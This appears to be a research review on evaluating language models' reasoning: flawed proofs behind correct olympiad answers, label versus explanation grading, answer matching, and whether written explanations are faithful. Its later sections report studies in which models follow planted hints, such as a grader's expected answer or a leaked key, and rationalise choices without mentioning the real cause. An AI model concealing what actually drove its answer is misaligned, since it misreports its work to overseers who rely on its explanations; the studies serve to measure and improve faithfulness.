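The gap between correct answers and sound reasoning is widest in competition mathematics, because a proof has to justify every step. Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, wrote 200 olympiad-level problems whose final answer is a number or a relation such as "≥". They told 29 models to show rigorous steps. A solution passed if its answer was right and four judges found no generalising from examples, missing steps, improper rounding or faulty arithmetic.

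| Model | Right answer | Right answer and sound steps | Share of right answers that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | 71.5% | 6.0% | 8% |
| o4-mini | 65.0% | 15.5% | 24% |
| o3 | 37.0% | 21.0% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.0% | 6.0% | 86% |

Of the 29 models, Grok 3 mini got the most answers right, while o3 produced the largest number of sound solutions. Gemini 2.5 Pro probably scored low because its response length was capped, since it did better with a higher limit.

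Guessing explains little of this gap. On the problems with six possible relations, luck accounts for about 8% of Grok 3 mini's right answers by the formula, but the judges failed the reasoning behind 89% of its right answers. A solver can often find the right number by testing a few easy values, such as setting all the variables equal. That is a sensible way to find an answer, but it doesn't prove that the answer holds for all values.

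Human graders found smaller gaps. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) used 112 problems from *MathArena* (2025), a benchmark in which a program checks final answers and two human judges grade each proof. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 had similar final-answer accuracy, but also requiring a valid proof lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by about 8% and o3's by almost 30%. When two graders marked the same proof, they agreed 90.4% of the time, which implies that each was wrong about 5% of the time. Grading errors could therefore account for part of Gemini's drop, but o3's is too large to be explained that way.

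Some competitions ask only for proofs, so a model can't score by finding a number. In *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025), experts graded 11 models on the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. The best model averaged 12.6 points out of 42, and seven scored below 5%. Models often claimed that a pattern in small cases held in general. Petrov and colleagues blame some bad habits on training that rewards a clearly marked final answer. One model, QwQ, correctly found that every even number solved a problem but gave only 2 as its answer.

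Models now prove previously unproved theorems, so these 2025 rates are out of date. LLM Stats' *USAMO 2026* lists a score of 36 out of 42 for MiniMax M3 on the following year's olympiad. Two judge models graded those proofs and the lower score counted, so the two years are not directly comparable. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* describes a test on research problems in which experts passed a proof if its flaws were minor and easy to fix, as journals do when they accept a paper with minor revisions. Sheng and colleagues' judges would have failed many such proofs.

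### Do right answers with bad reasons fail on new cases?

This premise has the weakest support. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues tested four models on the Spanish exam of January 2026, which took place after all four were released, so none could have seen it in training. All four scored 1 to 5 percentage points higher on it than on earlier exams, even though they had given bad reasons in 13% to 38% of their correct answers to older questions. However, the new exam had the same format and may have been easier.

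Larger changes to a question cause more errors. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), 38 models answered 60 graduate economics questions, and adding an irrelevant passage cut their accuracy from 62.2% to 49.1%. For *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it* (2026), Yang and Wang wrote 30 mechanics problems and a physically impossible version of each. Three recent models failed to reject the impossible version in 12 of 90 replies.

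These results show that some correct answers are fragile, but they don't show whether the fragile answers were the ones with flawed reasoning. A direct test would grade the reasoning first, then alter the questions and compare how often the model still answers correctly when its original reasoning was sound and when it was flawed. If the two rates were equal, flawed reasoning would be a poor predictor of future errors.

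### Does reading the reasons expose the problem?

Reading a model's explanations can reveal bad reasoning that its confidence does not. On the Spanish exam, the models were about as confident in correct answers that included a bad reason as in those whose reasons were all sound, so a hospital that trusted only the most confident answers would not have filtered out the bad reasons.

The reader has to know the subject to spot flawed reasoning, though. Jin and colleagues compared nine specialties and found that the physicians who answered more of the questions correctly also tended to find more flaws in GPT-4V's reasoning (a rank correlation of 0.92). Less able reviewers probably missed some flaws, so the true rate was probably higher than 35.5%. Coherence is not a reliable sign of sound reasoning either. In *Wrong and More Confident*, the irrelevant passage made the substance of the models'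 reasoning worse but left their explanations just as coherent.

Language models can miss these errors as well. Yeadon and colleagues asked eight models to check the physics solutions without the reference answer. On average, the models flagged about half of the 24 solutions that had a right answer and a false step, but they flagged about a third of the error-free solutions too. The strongest model, Anthropic's Fable 5, caught 73% of all solutions with an error, including those with wrong answers, and flagged only 4% of the error-free ones.

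A judge can also mark sound reasoning as wrong. One question on the Spanish exam included the false statement that a patient with advanced kidney disease was unlikely to have a high level of protein in the urine. Gemma-3-27B rejected the statement because a high level was likely, and the physician gave the same reason. The judge marked this reason wrong for three of the four models, and it seems to have misread the double negative. No physician checked the rest of its verdicts, so the rates of 13% to 38% may be too high.

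### Could the model be right and only the write-up wrong?

A model may work out an answer soundly and then describe its reasoning badly, so a bad explanation does not prove that the answer was luck. The Spanish exam offers some support for this. Gemma-3-27B got 77% of the 108 questions right when it gave only the number of an option, but 62% when it also had to write a reason for each option. The other three models lost 4 to 5 points. Gemma-3-27B got its higher score without writing any reasons, so that score can't have depended on written ones.

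A model may also do the opposite, guessing an answer and then finding a good argument for it. Counts of flawed explanations could therefore overstate or understate the number of lucky answers. *Process-Oriented, Behaviorally Anchored Assessment of Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* is a plan for a study that will score models' clinical reasoning. It avoids this problem by limiting its claims to the quality of the reasoning a model writes down, and leaves open whether that reasoning matches the model's internal computation.

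Whether the objection matters depends on how people use the output. If they need only the label, a bad explanation is a concern if it predicts wrong labels later, and there is little evidence that it does. But a bad explanation can immediately mislead anyone who reads it. MedGemma-27B correctly chose lung cancer as the most likely cause of a patient's newly clubbed fingers, but it rejected pulmonary fibrosis, saying that fibrosis does not usually cause clubbing. Fibrosis is a classic cause, so a medical student who read that answer would learn something false, regardless of how the model arrived at lung cancer.

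## Could better labels do the same job?

A person or a judge model had to read the reasoning to find the lucky guesses and faulty proofs behind correct answers. A benchmark builder could instead try to write questions that a model rarely gets right without sound reasoning, so that checking the label would be enough to catch these failures. This would keep the large practical advantages of labels.

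### The case for labels

A program scores a label in a fraction of a second and always gives the same label the same score. People are much slower, even with short answers. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025), people took more than a minute on average to compare a model's short answer with the correct one. The medical test in *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) has 3,076 questions. At one minute per answer, a person would need about 615 hours to grade twelve models on that many questions, and longer if the answers were full explanations.

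Because labels are cheap to score, a benchmark can use more questions, which makes its results more precise. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n questions is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

If a model gets 80% of questions right, the standard error of its score is 4 percentage points with 100 questions and 0.7 points with 3,000. Each of CGBench's explanation scores for GPT-4o covers only about 100 items, so a five-point gap between two models could easily be due to chance.

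Labels also make it easier to compare models across years. On MedQA-USMLE, a set of multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exam, Nananukul and Kejriwal list scores of 60.2% for Codex in 2022, 86.1% for GPT-4 in 2023 and 94.7% for the best models of 2026. Prompts may have changed, but the answers are still "A" to "D", and anyone can check them against the key. An explanation score also depends on the judge, and the company that runs the judge may update or withdraw it. Researchers can avoid that by keeping a fixed copy of an open-weight model, but they still have to trust its verdicts.

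Exact scoring requires the model to answer in the expected format. In CGBench's gene task, the program could read only 62% of DeepSeek R1's outputs, compared with 97% or more for the other three models.

### Taking the paper away

One way to catch bad reasoning without reading it is to remove the evidence and see whether the score falls. Queen and colleagues did this with CGBench's evidence-scoring task to test whether the models were relying on memory. They kept the rest of the prompt, including the variant, the disease and the rules, but replaced the text of the paper with its number in PubMed, a public index of biomedical papers. In a second version, they used a random paper's number.

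| Model | What it received | Pathogenic or benign | Strength | Exact code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | – | 0.524 | 0.144 | 0.038 |
| GPT-4o | Full paper | 0.861 | 0.517 | 0.383 |
| GPT-4o | The paper's number | 0.841 | 0.361 | 0.152 |
| GPT-4o | A random number | 0.462 | 0.161 | 0.055 |
| Llama 4 | Full paper | 0.837 | 0.471 | 0.361 |
| Llama 4 | The paper's number | 0.754 | 0.343 | 0.189 |
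| Llama 4 | A random number | 0.767 | 0.327 | 0.138 |
| o4-mini | Full paper | 0.743 | 0.494 | 0.420 |
| o4-mini | The paper's number | 0.876 | 0.429 | 0.238 |
| o4-mini | A random number | 0.851 | 0.342 | 0.196 |

*Precision at each level of the code.*

At the coarsest level, o4-mini did better without the paper (0.876) than with it (0.743). It did almost as well with the wrong paper number, so it wasn't recognising papers by their numbers. Queen and colleagues suggest that models already knew from training how experts had classified many of the variants. Another possibility is that most of the papers point towards disease, so a model that usually answers "pathogenic" scores well. The random-guessing baseline can't rule this out, because guessing gets about half of two-option items right however uneven the answers are. The score for always answering "pathogenic" would be a better baseline.

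GPT-4o did about as well with the paper's number as with the paper itself, but did worse than random guessing with the wrong number. It may have recognised some papers by number, or the mismatched numbers may have confused it.

The exact codes depended much more on the paper. Without it, o4-mini's precision fell from 0.420 to 0.238, and GPT-4o's fell by more than half. Queen and colleagues conclude that choosing an exact code requires understanding the paper. That is too strong, since 0.238 is still six times the precision of random guessing. Measured from that baseline, o4-mini kept about half of its precision without the paper:

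(0.238 − 0.038) / (0.420 − 0.038) ≈ 0.52

Llama 4 kept 47% and GPT-4o kept 33%. The models may have known which codes usually rest on published papers, because only 13 different codes appear in this task. They may still have used the papers when they had them, so these percentages don't show how often the models ignored the evidence.

The control needs no judge or expert, and it shows that the coarse labels are poor evidence that a model can read a paper. But it gives one figure for the whole benchmark, so a curator can't use it to check whether the model reasoned well about a particular variant.

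### Making bad reasoning change the answer

A more targeted test changes the evidence instead of removing it. Suppose someone edits the invented paper to say that the enzyme keeps 90% of its normal activity, but doesn't change the splicing result. PS3 would no longer apply. The model that gave answer A, which relied on the enzyme test, should now drop PS3. The model that gave answer B, which gave splicing as the cause, would probably keep PS3 and lose the point.

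A benchmark could pair each paper with a copy in which one fact has been edited to change the correct label, and give credit only when a model labels both versions correctly. A model that ignores the paper and gives the same answer twice would score zero, and one that guesses at random between "met" and "not met" would score 25% on average. An expert would have to check every edit, though, because a new number in the results may contradict the abstract. Each edit also tests only whether the answer depends on the fact that changed.

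Benchmarks can also use labels to score the steps towards an answer. CGBench's gene task asks for the category of each experiment and then for a score, which can be higher or lower than the default. GPT-4o and Llama 4 both found 79% of the categories that the curators had named, but GPT-4o's scores were off by 20% of the allowed range on average and Llama 4's by 39%. Random guessing was off by 30%. Llama 4 also did no better than random guessing at deciding whether to raise, lower or keep the default. With these labels, nobody has to read Llama 4's explanations to see that it could find the evidence but not weigh it.

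Step labels also have drawbacks. They hold every answer to the same steps, so a model loses points for citing a real experiment that the curator left out. A model may also learn the usual answer to each step, just as it can learn the usual verdict.

A third design is to require a number that is hard to get through faulty reasoning. For the invented paper, the question might be how far the variant's activity fell below that of the least active harmless variant. A model that had used only the splicing experiment couldn't answer it. In mathematics, programs can already check such answers, even when a model writes the same number in a different form.

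But it matters which number the question asks for. In the physics study by Yeadon and colleagues, the model that treated 11.79 and 11.85 as equal would have answered wrongly if the question had asked for the sum of the values instead of a count. Many scientific judgements, such as whether a test is validated well enough to qualify as strong evidence, do not naturally reduce to a number.

A test can also turn the explanation into a label by asking the model to choose one from a list. Liu, Lee and Linn (2011) gave 794 middle-school students multiple-choice science questions, followed by either a space to write an explanation or a list of explanations to choose from. Choosing an explanation was easier than writing one but harder than most of the ordinary multiple-choice questions. A program could score a model's choice exactly, but the list would show the model what a good reason looks like.

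### Replacing the options with short answers

The answer options alone can help a model pick the correct one. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to choose the correct option without seeing the question. It got 39% right on MMLU, a broad academic test with four options per question, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, which has ten. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the extra wrong options for MMLU-Pro, and they may have been easy to tell from the correct ones. On MMMU-Pro, which asks about images and also has ten options, Qwen3-4B scored 51% without the image or the question.

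Such clues are hard to remove. Other researchers created GoldenSwag as a cleaned-up version of the HellaSwag benchmark, but Qwen3-4B scored higher on it (93%) than on the original (87%). These results show that the clues exist, but not how often a model uses them when it can also read the question.

Chandak and colleagues propose *answer matching* as an alternative. The tested model receives only the question and writes a short answer, and a second model checks whether it means the same as the reference answer. To test the method, they compared several ways of grading Qwen2.5-7B's answers to hard mathematics problems with a program that could grade them reliably. They used Scott's π to measure agreement, which is closely related to Cohen's kappa and uses the same scale.

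| Grading method | Agreement with the program (π) |
|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Each option judged true or false separately | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 judges the answer without the key | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-1.7B matches the answer to the key | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 matches the answer to the key | 0.98 |

With the answer key, a model with 1.7 billion parameters did better than one with 671 billion without it. Most multiple-choice errors came from questions that Qwen2.5-7B got right with the options but wrong without them. The researchers then tested answer matching on questions answered in ordinary words, taken from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Recent large models agreed with a human grader about as well as a second human did.

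Although matching needs a second model, its total cost across 17 models was about the same as that of multiple choice or less, because models wrote longer responses when they had options. They often solved the problem first, found that their answer was not on the list and started again. Matching also changed the rankings. Several of OpenAI's smaller models moved up, while some open-weight models, including Llama 4 Scout on GPQA-Diamond, fell.

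The method works only if the question has one correct answer, apart from differences in wording. Chandak and colleagues had to drop more than half of the questions because they were too vague without the options or had several right answers. The remaining questions leaned towards science and mathematics. Matching an answer to the key can also be harder than checking it directly. If the task is to draw any network that contains a loop, it is easier to look for a loop than to compare the drawing with the one in the key.

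Nananukul and Kejriwal later removed the answer options from 2,576 medical exam questions, and the average accuracy of twelve models fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. MedGemma-4B and MedGemma-27B, both medically trained, fell the most, by 40.0 and 37.6 points. The average gap between each company's larger and smaller model grew from 10.1 to 13.4 points, so multiple choice had understated how far behind the smaller models were.

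Some of the 31-point drop probably comes from the questions themselves. Nananukul and Kejriwal used every question in the three sets, including any that made little sense without the answer options. An expert agreed with the judge on 49 of 50 verdicts, but a judge that follows the answer key correctly can still reject a reasonable answer to a vague question.

Withholding the options doesn't stop a model from recalling the answer either. When Nananukul and Kejriwal showed models only the options and asked them to work out the question, the best models succeeded about a quarter of the time. Models also answered the questions they had worked out more accurately than the rest, by 7.4 points with the options and 14.5 without them. This may be because easy questions are also easier to work out from their options, but the larger gap without options is a reason to combine answer matching with new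 questions.

### What research on exams has found

Examiners have argued about written and multiple-choice questions for decades. When the US National Board of Medical Examiners introduced multiple choice in the 1950s, some state medical boards stopped recognising its exams. Much of the research since then has been about whether the two formats measure the same thing.

Multiple-choice questions mostly measure the same thing as open-ended ones. *Should essays and other "open-ended"-type questions retain a place* summarises a meta-analysis by Rodriguez in which scores in the two formats had a correlation of 0.92 when the questions were the same and 0.85 when they differed. A later meta-analysis of 102 studies, *Effects of response format on achievement and aptitude assessment results*, reported a correlation of 0.67. The results are closer than they look because the higher figures are probably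 corrected for random error in the tests, while 0.67 is not. The correction divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities, where a reliability of 1 means no random error. If both reliabilities were 0.75, the corrected correlation would be 0.67/0.75, or about 0.89.

Some evidence suggests that written answers add little. Lukhele, Thissen and Wainer (1993), in *On the Relative Value of Multiple-Choice, Constructed Response, and Examinee-Selected Items*, analysed the US Advanced Placement exams in chemistry and American history and found that the written part gave little information beyond the multiple-choice part. Schult and Sparfeldt (2016) found that in two international school tests, one of reading and one of mathematics, the format made almost no difference to reliability or to the correlation with students' grades. They therefore argue that examiners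 should consider cost when choosing a format. The subject can matter, though. *On the equivalence of constructed-response and multiple-choice tests* (1977) reports that, among 199 eighth-graders, the formats were equivalent for mathematical reasoning but not for verbal comprehension.

Mee, Pandian and colleagues (2023), in *An experimental comparison of multiple-choice and short-answer questions*, ran a randomised comparison during a real medical exam. They took 100 multiple-choice questions and made a short-answer version of each, without the options. No student saw both versions of a question. Physicians rejected 29 of the short-answer versions as too ambiguous to score. On the other 71 questions, students got 80% right with options, taking 83 seconds per question, and 65% right without options, taking 105 seconds. Random guessing explains little of the difference, because on average only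 1% of students chose a question's least popular option.

The two versions were about equally good at separating stronger students from weaker ones, so the extra time matters. An earlier study had found a reliability of 0.69 for a multiple-choice test and 0.73 for a short-answer test with the same number of questions. Mee and colleagues calculated that students could answer about 28% more multiple-choice questions in the same time. If a test with reliability r becomes n times as long, its reliability becomes

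nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With r = 0.69 and n = 1.28, this gives 0.74, so the advantage of short answers disappears. The comparison is much worse for essays and other long answers. Mee and colleagues cite one estimate that open-ended exams need 4 to 40 times as long to be equally reliable.

### Why models are different from students

This research supports using labels to rank students, but it applies less well to language models. The short answers in Mee and colleagues' exam were at most 60 characters long, so they were closer to labels than to explanations.

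The correlations also come from people who learned a subject in broadly similar ways. A student who knows more chemistry usually does better in both formats. Training can separate the two skills in a model. When Lee and colleagues rewarded a small model only for correct ClinGen verdicts, its accuracy rose sharply while its evidence score fell. A correlation found in models trained one way may not hold for the next model, especially if its developers train it on labels.

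An exam also has a different purpose, which is usually to rank students or decide who passes. Two formats can do that equally well even if one is much harder. People who use a model's explanation need to know whether that explanation is correct. If label scores and explanation scores were highly correlated, they could use label scores to choose a model, but they would still have to check what it wrote.

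### What labels leave out

Controls, altered papers and step labels can expose many kinds of bad reasoning, but each tests something the benchmark builder thought of in advance. Missing caveats are especially hard to test this way. Suppose a model assigns PS3 to the invented variant but doesn't mention that the researchers used a laboratory cell line, which may behave differently from the patient's own tissue. If the benchmark included a question about the type of cells used, the model would probably answer correctly, but the question itself would be a hint that the cells matter.

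One of Mee and colleagues' questions shows how strong such a reminder can be. Students had to give the most appropriate next step in diagnosis, and the correct answer was that no further testing was needed. The question became very difficult without the options, probably because students assumed that they had to name a test. To find out whether a model would raise a caveat on its own, someone has to read an answer it wrote without being asked about the caveat.

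A model can also misdescribe an experiment in more ways than a benchmark can list. It might wrongly write that the three repeats used cells from three patients, and still choose PS3 at the right strength and report the right activity. MedGemma-27B falsely claimed that pulmonary fibrosis does not usually cause clubbed fingers, but it correctly answered "lung cancer", which would also have matched the key if the question had offered no options.

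## Does a written explanation show how the model reached its answer?

Missing caveats and misdescribed experiments appear only in what a model writes, so someone has to read it. But a model may compose its reasons after it has settled on an answer, and they may have little to do with how it got there. The objection to grading them has four steps:

1. An explanation is an output like any other. Training rewards text that people rate highly or that ends in a correct answer, and neither reward requires the text to describe how the model produced its label.
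2. A model can therefore write a good explanation for an answer that it recalled, guessed or reached through a shortcut.
3. A grader sees only the text, so that explanation gets the same score as an identical one that describes the model's real reasons.
4. The score therefore measures how well a model writes justifications, not how well it reasons.

Models can give explanations that do not reflect how they reached their answers. GPT-3, for example, explained answers it had not chosen as well as those it had. To study how often explanations misreport the real reasons, researchers have planted hints and tested whether explanations help to predict a model's behaviour. The conclusion also depends on what the score is for.

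### Planting a hint

To tell whether an explanation leaves out the real cause of an answer, researchers need to know that cause, so they introduce one themselves. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation should mention the hint.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues used this method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), the hints in that study included answers attributed to an authority, and models followed these hints without mentioning them. In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested two reasoning models, which write out long step-by-step working before they answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of the answers that a hint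 had changed, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 questions. Five kinds of hint added text to the question and together changed 10,276 answers. Young counted acknowledgements in two ways. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the model's reasoning depended on the hint. In the second, a program searched for keywords and passed only the unclear cases to three other judge models.

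| What the hint claimed | Answers changed | Acknowledged, by judge | Acknowledged, by keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
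| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the changed answers, by the judge's count. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained almost none of the difference.

These percentages depend heavily on the method. A model that mentions the professor but then argues for the same answer as if it had reached it independently would pass the keyword search but might fail with the judge. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, compared with 39% in the 2025 study. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the judge accepted more as an acknowledgement, and that the model may have changed.

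In some cases, the hint may also not have caused the switch, so the model had nothing to acknowledge. Young asked each question only once without a hint, and an uncertain answer may change by chance when the question is asked again. When Young only moved the wrong option to the top of the list, without adding text, models still switched to it 186 times. If chance caused 186 of the switches in the first row of the table, that would be more than a quarter of them.

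The rates also come from the models' working, which a user may never read. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young took 10,506 cases where a model had given the hinted wrong answer and searched the working and the final answer separately for keywords. In 55.4% of the cases, the working mentioned the hint and the final answer did not. Final answers are much shorter, so they will leave things out, but a grader who reads only the final answer would miss the hint in those cases.

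Asking the model afterwards doesn't reliably reveal what influenced its answer. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked two models to explain answers that a hint had changed. When the hint was the user's own opinion, Qwen3-8B named it in 1% of cases and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B never did. When the hint was a cue in an exam question, Qwen3-8B named it in 9% of cases and Qwen3.5-397B in 38%.

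A model that always attributed its answers to the hint would be no more faithful. Claude Opus 4.8, reading the same conversations as an outside observer, attributed every answer to the user's opinion, even those the opinion had not changed. Opus would get a perfect score on a test that included only changed answers.

Planted hints are artificial, but Karvonen and colleagues found similar gaps without them. In one conversation, a user asked for a story about two television shows from a list of 14. Qwen3-8B chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 attempts, and its written reasoning gave the show's popularity as the reason. When the researchers moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, the model chose it only 4 times out of 30.

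Success with hints is also a poor guide to whether explanations are faithful in other cases. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, rewarded models for reasoning that let a second model predict their answers to an altered question. Training improved the predictions by 35 percentage points when the alteration removed a hint, but by 2 points when it was an ordinary change, such as asking about the least of something instead of the most.

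### Predicting the model's next answer

Hase and Potts base their reward on *simulatability*, which is how well an explanation helps a reader predict the model's answers to new questions. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly. A reader would expect the same model to answer that penguins can fly. If it answers that they can't, its explanation did not describe the rule it was using.

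A complete and faithful explanation would let a reader predict the model's behaviour, so an explanation that doesn't help with prediction is either incomplete or unfaithful. But helping a reader predict the model doesn't prove that an explanation is complete or faithful. Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) point out in *ALMANACS* that a calculus lesson would help a reader predict a model that usually gets calculus right, even if the lesson contained nothing about the model.

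Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on yes-or-no questions that required several facts. People who had read an explanation predicted the models' answers to related questions with about 80% accuracy. In one case, GPT-4 contradicted its own explanation. It said that a bacon sandwich would be hard to find in Casablanca because Muslims generally avoid pork, but then said that pork belly would not be. How plausible people found an explanation had almost no correlation (about 0.02) with how well it predicted the model's answers.

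The 80% figure has no baseline, because nobody made the same predictions without an explanation. Mills and colleagues added that comparison. They asked GPT-4 to predict how two small models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, would answer yes-or-no questions on 12 topics, such as hiring decisions and moral dilemmas. GPT-4 first saw ten similar questions and the model's answers, with or without explanations. Averaged across the topics, none of the four kinds of explanation they tested improved its predictions. The models' own written reasons left the average prediction error unchanged at 0.10 for one model and raised it from 0.08 to 0.10 for the other. The result may not hold for stronger models, or for easier tests, since GPT-4 had to apply explanations of old questions to new ones.

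Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found better results with 18 newer models. Each model read a short description, such as a patient's age, symptoms and test results, and predicted an outcome, such as heart disease. Five other models then predicted its answer for a real second case that differed in one or two details. They did this with and without the first model's explanation. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

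(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raised accuracy from 70% to 79%, for example, it would deliver 30% of the possible improvement (9 of 30 percentage points). The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. The average was highest for diabetes, at 43%, and lowest for moral dilemmas, at 6%. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it preferred not to intervene. When the researchers swapped the men and women, GPT-5.2 swerved.

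All five predictors got the answer wrong after reading the explanation for about 5% to 15% of the predictions, depending on the model. An average gain can therefore hide explanations that badly mislead readers.

Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer.

| Model family | Improvement from its own explanations | Improvement from another family's explanations |
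|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations were consistently better, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. But the other family's explanations produced 88% to 95% of the same improvement, so most of the benefit must come from information an outsider could supply, such as which symptoms usually matter.

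The timing of an explanation may also matter. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested three models on questions about short passages. Predictions of a model's answers improved by about 3 to 4 percentage points with explanations the model wrote after answering, and by 18 to 24 points with step-by-step reasoning it wrote before answering. Much of the gain again came from information about the task. Llama 3's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24 points and predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.

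Other recent tests found little or no benefit. Karvonen and colleagues collected surprising responses to mostly real user prompts and asked five predictors, from a small open model to Opus 4.8, whether a specific edit to the prompt would change each response. Explanations by the untrained Qwen models did not help any of the predictors. The researchers suggest that unusual behaviour on open-ended prompts may be harder to explain than a classification based on a few listed facts. Reading a genetics paper resembles both tasks in some ways, so neither result settles how faithful CGBench's explanations were.

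Human readers may gain less from explanations than models do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), Hong and Roth had 28 people predict GPT-4's answers. Their accuracy was 61.4% without explanations and 63.4% with them, a difference that could easily be chance with 700 predictions in each condition. Their confidence rose far more than their accuracy.

### Why a sound argument can be enough

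The evidence supports much of the objection. Explanations often omit a known cause of the model's answer, and when they help with prediction, it is partly because they describe the task. Grading them may still test more than writing ability.

Scientists give reasons so that other people can check them. A published paper rarely describes the hunch or accident that led to an experiment, and reviewers judge its argument on the evidence. Philosophers of science call the process of reaching an idea the context of discovery and the argument for it the context of justification. A chemist who guesses a structure and then confirms it with good measurements has a sound argument, even though the measurements played no part in the guess.

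The same reasoning applies to the model that recognized the invented variant from a public database but cited the enzyme test. A curator can confirm the test result in the paper, and that result supports PS3 however the model arrived at the code. The model also had to find the right experiment and report it correctly, which takes more than fluent writing.

This reply is weaker if the model leaves out evidence. A model that has already settled on PS3 may cite the enzyme test and ignore a better experiment in which the variant worked normally. Every sentence of its explanation would be true, but the conclusion could still be wrong. A grader judging soundness therefore has to check the evidence the model cited and also look for contrary evidence in the paper.

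Readers who can't check the paper have a harder time judging a model's explanations, which become less useful to them as the model gets better at defending wrong answers. Suppose half of a model's codes are right, and it can write a convincing case for 90% of the right ones. If it can also do so for 10% of the wrong ones, a convincing case raises the chance that a code is right from 50% to 90%. If it can do so for 60% of the wrong ones, the chance rises only to 60%.

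People reconstruct their reasons too. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson describe asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but none of them gave its position as a reason. Qwen3-8B made much the same mistake about *Phineas and Ferb*. The shoppers were not experts making a professional judgement, so the study doesn't show how often curators reconstruct their reasons. But when a ClinGen panel votes on a curator's classification, it too judges the evidence rather than how the curator reached the classification.

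### Checking one answer or predicting the next

An explanation can be something for a reader to check or a description of how the model works. A curator reviewing a single result needs an explanation they can check. If the evidence is real, complete and strong enough for the code, the curator can accept the result even if the explanation doesn't show how the model reached it.

A laboratory that plans to run a model on thousands of variants without reviewing each one needs to know how the model will behave on new cases. The model that relied on the database might fail on a variant that no database lists, and the laboratory could not predict this from the model's sound explanation of the enzyme test. The laboratory therefore needs evidence that the model's explanations are faithful, which a soundness score cannot provide.

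The laboratory can change the input and see whether the answer changes, instead of relying on the model's own explanation. As Karvonen and colleagues note, anyone who can run a model can do this. In one of their tests, Gemma-3-27B misstated the output of a short piece of code in 26 of 30 responses. When they renamed the code's two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30, so the names had caused most of the errors.

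A benchmark builder could also use pairs of original and edited papers to test explanations. If a model cites the enzyme result as its reason for PS3 but keeps PS3 when the edited paper reports near-normal activity, its answer probably did not depend on that result. This check isn't conclusive, because a model may have two good reasons for an answer and mention only one. If the paper also contained a rescue experiment that supported PS3, the builder would have to change both results to find out whether the model used either.

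## When is an expert's explanation a good standard to grade against?

Editing a paper and asking the model again can show what its answer depends on, but not whether an expert would accept its reasons. CGBench and similar benchmarks test that by comparing the model's text with an expert's reference explanation. The comparison is fair only if the expert had the same evidence and question as the model, and if other experts would accept the explanation. Many reference explanations don't meet these conditions because the experts wrote them for other readers.

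### Where reference explanations come from

| Source | Intended reader | What the writer tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Curators' notes | Other curators and laboratories | Rules and methods that these readers already know |
| Peer reviews | The paper's authors and the editors who decide on it | Why the sound parts of the paper are sound |
| Published case discussions | Doctors and students | Routine findings, and wrong turns on the way to the diagnosis |
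| Court reasoning | The parties and later courts | Facts and arguments that the ruling did not need |
| Text commissioned for a benchmark | The benchmark's builders | Anything the instructions did not ask for |

An expert who writes a case discussion usually already knows the diagnosis, and can build the argument around the clue that turned out to matter. A model that considers three possible diagnoses may reason well and still produce an explanation unlike the published one.

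Benchmark builders can also misread records they did not write. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome*, checked two older datasets of rulings by the European Court of Human Rights. In one, 3,549 training cases were labelled "no violation", but the Court had reached that finding in only 652 of them. Most of the others were cases the Court had declined to examine, so it had not decided whether anyone's rights had been violated.

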